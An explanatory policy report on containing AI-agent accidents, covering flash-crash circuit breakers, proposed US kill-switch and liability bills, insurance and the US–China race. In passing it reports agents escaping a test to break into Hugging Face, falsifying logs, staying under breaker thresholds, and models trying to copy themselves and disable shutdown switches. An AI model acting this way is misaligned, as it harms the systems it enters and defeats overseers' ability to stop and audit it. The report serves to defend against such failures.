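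## How can a government stop an accident from spreading?

How far an accident spreads depends on how tightly systems are coupled and whether someone can quickly switch off the right ones. Reports and investigations mostly help prevent the next accident. The most useful experience with containing accidents comes from financial markets, where computers have long reacted to one another faster than people can follow.

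### The crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account that the two US market regulators published that September. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

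FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes a feedback loop between the fund's selling program and high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon sold them again, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, the program would sell 2,700 a minute instead of 900. Over about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

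The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before. In a 2014 version of the study, they concluded that these traders had contributed to the crash without causing it. Bad intent may also have played a part. US authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

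At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, because pending orders could have pushed the price down too far at once. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no sales went through until an auction set a new price. Prices then steadied and soon rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The timing suggests that the five-second pause was enough to break the loop, though a single recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it.

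The shares of individual companies fared worse. The plunge triggered automatic pauses at many trading firms, whose staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether their systems could cope. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier levels. Nobody can reverse the theft of a password this way, so an accident with AI agents may be harder to repair.

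### Do market circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that automatically halts activity when it passes a set limit. US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988, after stocks fell 22.6 percent in one day the previous October. The 2010 crash did not trip them, so regulators introduced breakers for single shares and lowered the market-wide limits. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) gives the current market-wide limits, and WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes those for single shares.

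| Breaker | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Whole market, level 2 | Falls 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| Whole market, level 3 | Falls 20% | No more trading that day |
| Single share | Price moves 5% within five minutes for large companies, 10% for most others | No trades beyond the limit; a five-minute pause if the price stays there |

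The market-wide breakers tripped four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own safeguard, and their comparison of those four days with other days cannot show what would have happened without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts brought buyers back to the shares that had fallen furthest.

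Research on narrower pauses is also divided. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that US pauses helped traders settle on a price but made the market more volatile afterwards. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied 10,000 shares and other instruments in the EU and found significantly lower volatility after a halt, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

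A poorly designed circuit breaker can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide breakers with limits set close together, at 5 and 7 percent. Both tripped twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "magnet effect", in which prices swing more as the market nears a limit, which makes the market more likely to reach it.

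Breakers can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, falling prices set off 1,278 trading halts in individual securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that one exchange's narrow price limits slowed the funds' recovery. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago exchange still halted futures trading by hand, about a minute after the share markets stopped, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

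Evidence from markets reasonably supports short automatic halts, provided the limits are far enough apart and connected markets stop together. The evidence for letting each firm or exchange design its own halts is much weaker.

### Loosening the links between agents

A stock exchange sees every trade, and every trade passes through its computers. An AI regulator has neither advantage, because AI agents work across many companies' systems and no single number, like a share price, shows that a group of them is going wrong. Companies first need to know which agents are running.

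The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in September 2026, deals mainly with stopping accidents from spreading. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes standards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write on how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, detect behaviour outside its approved limits and revoke its access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when buying and using agents, but the standards would be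 voluntary for most other organisations.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Infoblox, for example, praised the bill's use of the domain name system (the internet's address book), which is part of the company's business. The idea is still sound, since a company cannot cut off an agent it doesn't know about. PYMNTS reported that NIST had already started an initiative on agent standards without the bill.

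Only some of the standards would have helped much in July. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it would have learned little from an inventory. Hugging Face could not have relied on the agents to identify themselves, because they were breaking in. Tamper-proof logs would have helped more, since some agents falsified records of their actions. A reliable way to detect agents using a service for an unapproved purpose would also have helped more. Identification works best for agents that companies run openly and that go wrong by accident.

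The next step is to limit what agents can do. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, suggests several simple controls. A rate limiter caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If an agent mistakenly keeps ordering the same part, a cap of 20 orders an hour gives staff a chance to notice before it has placed thousands. Companies can also restrict an agent to the systems it needs, and apply the same limits to their suppliers' agents. Such limits add slack to tightly coupled systems.

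A company that caps each agent's orders also needs to limit the group's total, because a thousand agents that each stay within 20 orders an hour can still place 20,000. Exceeding that total could trip a circuit breaker, but a group as resourceful as the July agents could learn of the threshold and stay just below it, or rush to act before the breaker tripped, as traders sometimes do.

Governments can make limits compulsory in critical infrastructure. US reliability standards already require operators of important grid control systems to deny network access by default and record a reason for each connection they allow. This rule applies to AI agents as well as other software. Jackson also proposes that operators learn to distinguish agents' traffic from other traffic so that they can block it in an emergency. Operators could permit a narrow range of behaviour at first and widen it as they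 learn what the system can tolerate. For a few functions, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, the simplest safeguard may be to allow no agents.

Testing many agents together can show whether the limits are tight enough. The tester would introduce a fault and count how many agents it reached. Suppose each failing agent makes 1.2 others fail on average. The failure then tends to grow, and the twentieth round would add about 38 agents. If tighter permissions remove a quarter of the links, the average falls to 0.9 and the failure dies out after reaching about ten agents in total. A small change in the number of links matters much more when the average is near 1 than when it is far above 1. The calculation assumes that agents fail independently, so it understates the danger when the agents are all copies of one model with the same flaw.

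### Who could order a shutdown?

When limits fail, the developer can usually stop the agents fastest. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But eight days passed before an alert led OpenAI to the July intrusion, so a fast switch would have made almost no difference without better monitoring.

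No U.S. federal law requires a developer to have such a switch. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require one. It would cover companies that run a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others, even if they didn't develop it. It would apply only if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut it down entirely. The officials writing the rules would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mostly to major developers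 and system builders.

The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security order any of the required steps after a "covered incident". The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company, not the government, would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and warn users as far as practicable. Officials would check that it had complied. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it.

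Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, interference with a shutdown and a model hiding its actions from a monitor, even when these cause no physical harm. The secretary could therefore act before a catastrophe, but only after an incident had occurred. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary act on an imminent risk.

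The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", an odd gap given that the July attack began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in structured testing, which the bill does not define. Lawmakers could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

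Other governments already have similar powers. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Chinese regulators can suspend a service. But officials must first establish what has happened, which is likely to take hours at best, so these powers are closer to shutting an exchange for the day than to the five-second trading pause of 2010. Faster failures need limits that take effect automatically.

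### Where a shutdown fails

A shutdown order works only on computers that the company controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No order can recall those copies. A government could tell cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous model, but users with their own machines, or in other countries, could keep running it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider how a company releases its weights, but as introduced it covers only companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar. For published models, safeguards have to be put in place before release or added to the systems that AI agents might attack.

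Copies may also exist because someone stole the weights or the model copied itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. A runaway copy of a frontier model would be fairly hard to hide because it needs a lot of specialised hardware, but smaller models need much less.

Code that a model's agents have installed, like the code the July agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, can keep running after the model stops. So responders have to clean up each system separately.

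A shutdown can stop too much as well. Many customers' AI systems may share a data centre, and Jackson points out that operators cannot easily tell whose system is misbehaving. Cutting the power or the network connection stops everyone's. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that rely on a model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Suddenly switching off a widely used model could do similar damage once airlines and hospitals depend on it. If all its customers moved to the same backup at once, the backup might fail too, much as buyers disappeared in 2010 when trading firms paused together.

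### Planning for loss of control

Officials and companies need to decide before an accident who will do what. US nuclear regulation is a good model. Plants classify an emergency at one of four levels, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", using criteria agreed with the regulator. They must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and they hold a full exercise with those authorities about every two years. As a result, nobody has to negotiate during an accident over whether it is serious enough to require action.

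Existing plans for responding to cyberattacks are less suited to AI accidents. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victim. In an AI accident there may be no attacker to pursue, and the developer whose AI agents are carrying out the attack may be best placed to stop it.

A plan for loss of control could define levels of severity and attach specific duties to each, because a scale is useful in an emergency only if each level leads to particular actions. If an agent left its test environment, the developer would stop it and inform the government. If agents entered another organisation's systems, the national cyber agency would warn possible victims and ask other developers to check their records. If the operators could not stop the system, or it threatened essential services, the government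 would coordinate with cloud companies and network operators to cut it off. OpenAI's agents would have reached the first level by late May and the second on July 11. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale of loss of control could provide the levels.

Exercises would show whether the plan works. Before each market halt in March 2020, exchanges and regulators joined a conference call using a contact list prepared in advance. Developers, cloud companies and utilities could practise a similar call at night or on a holiday, when few staff are on duty. They could also actually switch off a model to see which services fail.

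China has written AI emergencies into national plans. Its general emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security risks among the dangers to prepare for. According to Jackson, the government's AI+ initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The latest five-year plan adds a system for managing risks throughout an AI system's life. These documents state goals but give outsiders little idea of who would detect an accident or how quickly anyone could stop it.

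Jackson's paper has the most practical list of measures, and it covers many organisations that never develop AI themselves.

| Who acts | Preparation | During an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Give agents narrow, temporary access; keep some money in an account they cannot reach | Use the fallback; report misbehaviour |
| Firms | Limit the speed and permissions of their own and others' agents; include AI failures in continuity plans | Isolate their networks until others resolve the incident |
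| Infrastructure operators | Keep manual or older systems working; build ways to shut off one data-centre customer | Block agents' traffic; find the cause quickly |
| State and local governments | Learn where AI could affect the public; run exercises; check their legal powers | Coordinate the response over communications that do not depend on AI |
| National government | Share warnings across industries; help others prepare | Respond and investigate credibly |

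Firefighters can have the electricity cut to a burning building, but local officials may not know whether they have the legal power to do the same to a data centre running AI agents that are disrupting the area. Jackson warns that officials may not work out in time what to shut down unless they have prepared with local companies.

Solid evidence supports keeping manual systems. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within hours because crews could operate the substations by hand. Such backups cost money every year, and staff lose the skill if they never practise. The evidence for many of the other measures is more indirect, since Jackson draws heavily on civil defence and on counterterrorism after the September 11 attacks.

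Jackson also explains why companies may do too little on their own. Suppose that ten connected companies each have a 5 percent chance a year of starting an accident that hits all ten. Each company then has about a 40 percent chance a year of being hit. A company that eliminates its own chance of starting an accident still has a 37 percent chance of being hit, but if all ten halve their chances of starting one, that figure drops to 22 percent. The companies could agree among themselves to do this, or a regulator could set a minimum standard for companies whose systems are closely connected.

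### Could shutdown powers do harm?

A government could use a shutdown power against companies or speech that it dislikes. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access for five days during protests against it. In 2010, US senators had proposed a bill to create emergency powers over critical networks, which critics called an "internet kill switch". The sponsors later added a clause denying the president any authority to shut down the internet, but Congress never passed the bill.

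The AI Kill Switch Act has some protections against abuse, including court review and a report to Congress on every order. However, it defines loss of control to include a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. The assistant that changed a gym's booking rules might qualify if it ran on a large enough model. A hostile secretary could probably find something similar in any major developer's records. Orders would also have no expiry date, unlike those under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could fix both weaknesses by requiring a serious risk of harm and making orders lapse after a few days unless a judge extends them.

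An honest official could also do damage by acting on a false alarm. Suppose switching off a model costs its users $200 million a day, and the accident it might prevent would cost $10 billion. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 2 percent. A week's shutdown would cost $1.4 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 14 percent. A short pause therefore needs much less evidence than a long one, which is another reason for orders to expire. Good backups lower the daily cost and make early action easier to justify.

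An intruder or a disgruntled employee could use the shutdown switch to disrupt thousands of businesses at once, so a developer could require two people to approve the shutdown of a public service. The second approval might take a few minutes, which would be too slow for agents escaping from a test, so one person should be able to stop those agents without a second approval.

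## Can liability and insurance make developers more careful?

Shutting down a model doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. They usually have to sue, and the possibility of paying large damages gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand. An advantage of liability over a testing rule is that officials don't need to know which precautions work, because the developer chooses them. But liability only works if victims can win their cases and collect the money, and emergent accidents make both harder.

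### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss multiplied by its probability. By that test, a developer is negligent if it skips a $5 million precaution that would prevent $10 million of damage on average. Courts rarely have such figures and mostly ask what a sensible company would have done.

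Hugging Face would have a fairly good negligence case over the July attack, because OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages and had not switched on the monitoring software. But if every company had behaved reasonably, the victim would get nothing. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so a shop that lost a week's sales because agents had disabled its payment provider might have no claim.

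Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. Neither category clearly covers the July attack, because courts have not settled whether testing an AI model counts as unusually dangerous, and OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a federal court let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. But a victim who blames a product's design often has to show that a safer design was reasonable, which brings back much of the argument about fault.

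Strict liability suits emergent risk better than negligence does, because the developer pays even for harm from unforeseen interactions between agents. The developer therefore has a reason to study these interactions, and to run fewer agents if it cannot make the interactions safe. But developers also pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which may discourage useful products.

### Senator Hawley's plan

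The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes a former Justice Department cybercrime official, Leonard Bailey, who would not bring a charge under the law as it stands. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argues that developers can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that the law already has a clause on recklessness, but that clause covers reckless damage by someone who intentionally entered a computer without permission, so prosecutors would still have to show intent.

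In a newspaper article on September 29, 2026, and at a hearing the next day, Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed making companies liable for agents they design recklessly, and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly. MeriTalk reported that the plan also included tougher criminal penalties. On October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. It has not become law. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring listed it among the proposals likely to come up in the next Congress.

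MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

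Hawley emphasizes recklessness, but the bill holds developers to a standard close to ordinary negligence. OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew of the danger in July, since it was testing how well its models could hack. The case would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill is much less useful for accidents that involve no hacking. It would probably not apply if agents crashed a market using accounts they had permission to use.

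Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. This threat deters executives even when a fine would not, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. But it could make staff more guarded with investigators after an accident.

Other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, Hawley's earlier bill with Democrat Dick Durbin, would let victims bring product liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

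### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A precaution that removed the risk for $250 million a year would leave society $750 million better off but the firm $150 million worse off. Making the firm liable for more would not help, because it could not pay.

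Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might not. On its first day of trading in November 2026, however, Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Inability to pay is now mainly a problem for smaller developers and much larger disasters. Still, a company's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it depends on expected profits, which a disaster might wipe out, and on skilled staff, who can leave.

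Owners also lose future profits if their firm fails, which can make them more careful. In an economic model that Trout discusses, this effect depends on which cause of failure the firm fears most. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous accident may take more care than is worthwhile. One that mainly fears failing for lack of profit takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Developers that believe they must win a race or go out of business are closer to the second case.

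The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for risks they took even when the worst did not happen. If an accident caused $50 million of harm and showed that the developer had also run a 1 percent risk of a $100 billion disaster, which it could not have paid for, a court could add punitive damages of up to $1 billion. The firm would be charged for the larger risk while it could still pay. But a jury would have to settle on a probability that experts dispute.

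### How compulsory insurance is meant to help

Insurance collects some of the money in advance. Suppose the $10 billion firm had to buy $20 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $200 million a year, and losses above the policy limit would cost the firm another $100 million on average from its own assets. The firm would then bear $300 million of the $1 billion and would gain by paying $250 million for the precaution. This assumes the insurer notices the precaution and cuts the premium. With a flat premium, the firm would save only $100 million by taking the precaution, so it would skip it. For accidents costing less than $20 billion, a flat premium would leave the firm with almost no financial reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

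Trout distinguishes insurers that reduce risk from those that merely price it. Insurers reduce risk when they inspect clients, refuse to cover bad practices or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the ratings. In other cases, insurers have charged too little to win customers, or have helped clients comply only on paper and hide information.

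Trout's analysis suggests that insurers of frontier AI could do the most to prevent rare disasters that harm outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits crimes. Customers already push developers to fix frequent faults. An insurer that covers several developers would also have more reason to pay for safety research than a single developer whose competitors would share the benefit. But fair premiums alone would not stop a race, because each firm would face much the same trade-off as before. Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The requirement would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since that would provide no outside check.

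Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the study. Much of the argument is theoretical, but Trout cites some good evidence from the oil industry. A study by Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement in Texas substantially improved small oil and gas firms' environmental record. Some of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Oil spills are far more common and better understood than AI disasters, so insurers can price them more easily.

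Insurers also don't sell nearly enough AI cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.05% of a $100 billion loss. Large developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody offers it. Before its IPO, Anthropic warned investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Many insurers are withdrawing cover, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Developers could not buy $20 billion of cover today, so a law that required it immediately would in effect be a ban.

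### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar insurance shortage in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear plant. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy the available insurance and had the government cover the next $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the industry.

| Layer | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
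| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Every operator of a large reactor, after an accident | About $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments; nearly $16 billion from about 95 reactors |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically; Congress would decide | None set |

After a serious accident, nuclear operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove fault. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet drawn on the industry pool.

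The pool makes every operator pay for a disaster at any plant, which gives utilities another reason to inspect one another through INPO. But its rates do little to reward safety because, as Trout points out, they are essentially flat. A separate insurer owned by the utilities, which covers damage to the plants themselves, has done better by factoring INPO's grades into its premiums.

The limit on liability also leaves a large risk with the public. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, although that includes dismantling the plant. A similar bill in the United States would far exceed the $16 billion limit.

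If the six companies that signed the White House Accord shared an AI pool of the same size, each would owe about $2.7 billion after a disaster. The largest could afford this, and with only six members, each would have good reason to watch the others. But an AI accident could involve several members' agents at once, unlike a nuclear accident, which usually starts at one plant with one operator.

### When no one company is at fault

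Suppose AI agents from three companies together disable a payment system and cause $900 million in losses. Each company tested its agents well, and no one can tell from the records which agent started the failure. A negligence claim against any of them would probably fail.

Lawmakers could make the companies jointly liable, so that victims could collect the full amount from any of them. If one went bankrupt, the other two would pay $450 million each. A March 2026 draft bill from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn combines strict liability for developers with joint liability for developers and deployers who contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Strict liability is essential because joint liability only determines who pays once the companies are liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a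 California court held two hunters liable because both had fired carelessly and neither could prove whose shot had hit the victim.

Joint liability would give companies a reason to keep good logs and avoid dealing with badly controlled agents, which would make their systems less tightly coupled. But sharing the loss weakens each company's incentive to prevent accidents. If ten companies share a $1 billion loss equally, one that lowers the chance of the accident by a percentage point prevents $10 million of expected damage but saves itself only $1 million. In 1988, the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed dealing with water pollution from many farms by charging each one according to the total pollution rather than its own share. Under that rule, each of the ten AI companies would pay the full $1 billion, or $10 billion in total. Each would have the right incentive, but careful companies would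 pay heavily for accidents they could barely influence, and small ones might go bankrupt.

A compensation fund would pay victims without a long dispute over causes. The United States has one for oil spills, financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil. The fund can pay for the clean-up when nobody can identify the spiller. An AI fund could charge developers for computing power or for each agent with network access. This would discourage running huge numbers of agents, but a careful developer would pay as much per agent as a careless one.

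The government could instead vary the charge with the risk. Trout has suggested that it insure disasters too large for the market and charge developers premiums based on risk, in effect taxing risk. Governments have often priced such cover badly, as with US flood insurance, and estimates of the risk from AI would be much rougher. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is closer to 1 in 1,000, which would make the fair premium $1 billion a year, or 1 in 10,000, which would make it $100 million.

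### Harm from competition itself

If companies cut safety testing to compete and an accident follows, they may argue that their testing met the industry's normal standard, but courts do not have to accept this defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. Liability can therefore discourage companies from competing at the expense of safety, if doing so leads to an identifiable accident and the companies can pay for the damage.

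A general tax on computing power would do less, because developers would still benefit from releasing first. A charge for skipping tests could cancel that benefit if it exceeded the profit competitors would gain from a delay. But officials would have to define the tests and check that developers ran them, and if they could do that, they could simply require the tests.

Liability and insurance can do little about competition between states. US law generally shields the government from claims over wartime combat, so the families of the children killed at Minab would be unlikely to win compensation from it in an American court, whatever part AI played. A US court or tax also cannot make a rival government pay for the risks its AI programme creates.

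## Does preventing accidents cost a country its lead over rivals?

Safety measures can slow developers down, and a government that imposes them only on its own companies may fear falling behind a rival. In the American debate, that rival is nearly always China. The evidence suggests that many useful precautions slow developers only a little, and that a serious accident can set them back far more. But nobody has directly measured how safety rules affect a country's position, and even a small delay would matter greatly if a lead of a few months could become permanent.

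### Accidents in national AI strategies

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) assumes that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan instructs federal agencies to find and repeal regulations that could hinder AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025). It also includes some work on accidents, such as research on understanding and controlling models, better ways to evaluate them, and more government capacity to respond to incidents. However, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that it applies mainly to the government, not to private companies. The plan could help officials learn about accidents, but it does not require developers to prevent them.

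President Trump prioritized winning the AI race throughout the autumn of 2026. On September 13, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the government could add guardrails, but that critics were raising "things that won't happen". The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) also reports that he thought winning would help address the risks. Later that month, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

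By early November, according to Reuters, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported on November 19 that Trump had told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are consistent if Trump accepts voluntary safeguards, like those in the White House Accord, but objects to binding ones.

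China's leaders also describe AI as a contest. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". China's 15th Five-Year Plan and AI+ initiative both include plans for managing risk. On November 3, 2026, the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

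The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay has no legal force, but it weakens the claim that Beijing has never considered the danger.

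China has loosened rules as well as tightened them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the final version of China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency is strategic and may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

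The European Union's strategy gives safety the most weight, mainly through the AI Act. But the EU too has begun to worry about competitiveness. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI, and asked companies how it could lighten the Act's burden on smaller firms.

Jackson compared the American, Chinese and European strategies and found that none of the three governments treats skill at managing AI accidents as a way to get ahead. The closest is an American aim to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. All three treat safety as something to balance against competition or pursue for its own sake.

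### The argument that rules would help China

Opponents of strict rules argue that the country that leads in AI will set the world's technical standards and gain large economic and military benefits. Politicians in both parties hold this view. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Vice President JD Vance fears that if Americans pause to work on safety, they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* cites both remarks to argue against them.

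Critics also argue that rules slow companies down and that a rival will not follow them. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulations. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's order on AI safety had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

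Supporters of this argument also expect a lead to last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls limit China's access to the best chips, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built a model into their work. Supporters also argue, as the political scientist A.F.K. Organski did, that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to attack.

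Some who hold this view think accidents are unlikely; Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". Others have held it while accepting that AI carries risks. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accepts that military AI may be imperfectly aligned but thinks moving too slowly is the greater risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. He has since called for a slowdown coordinated among democratic governments and negotiated with China.

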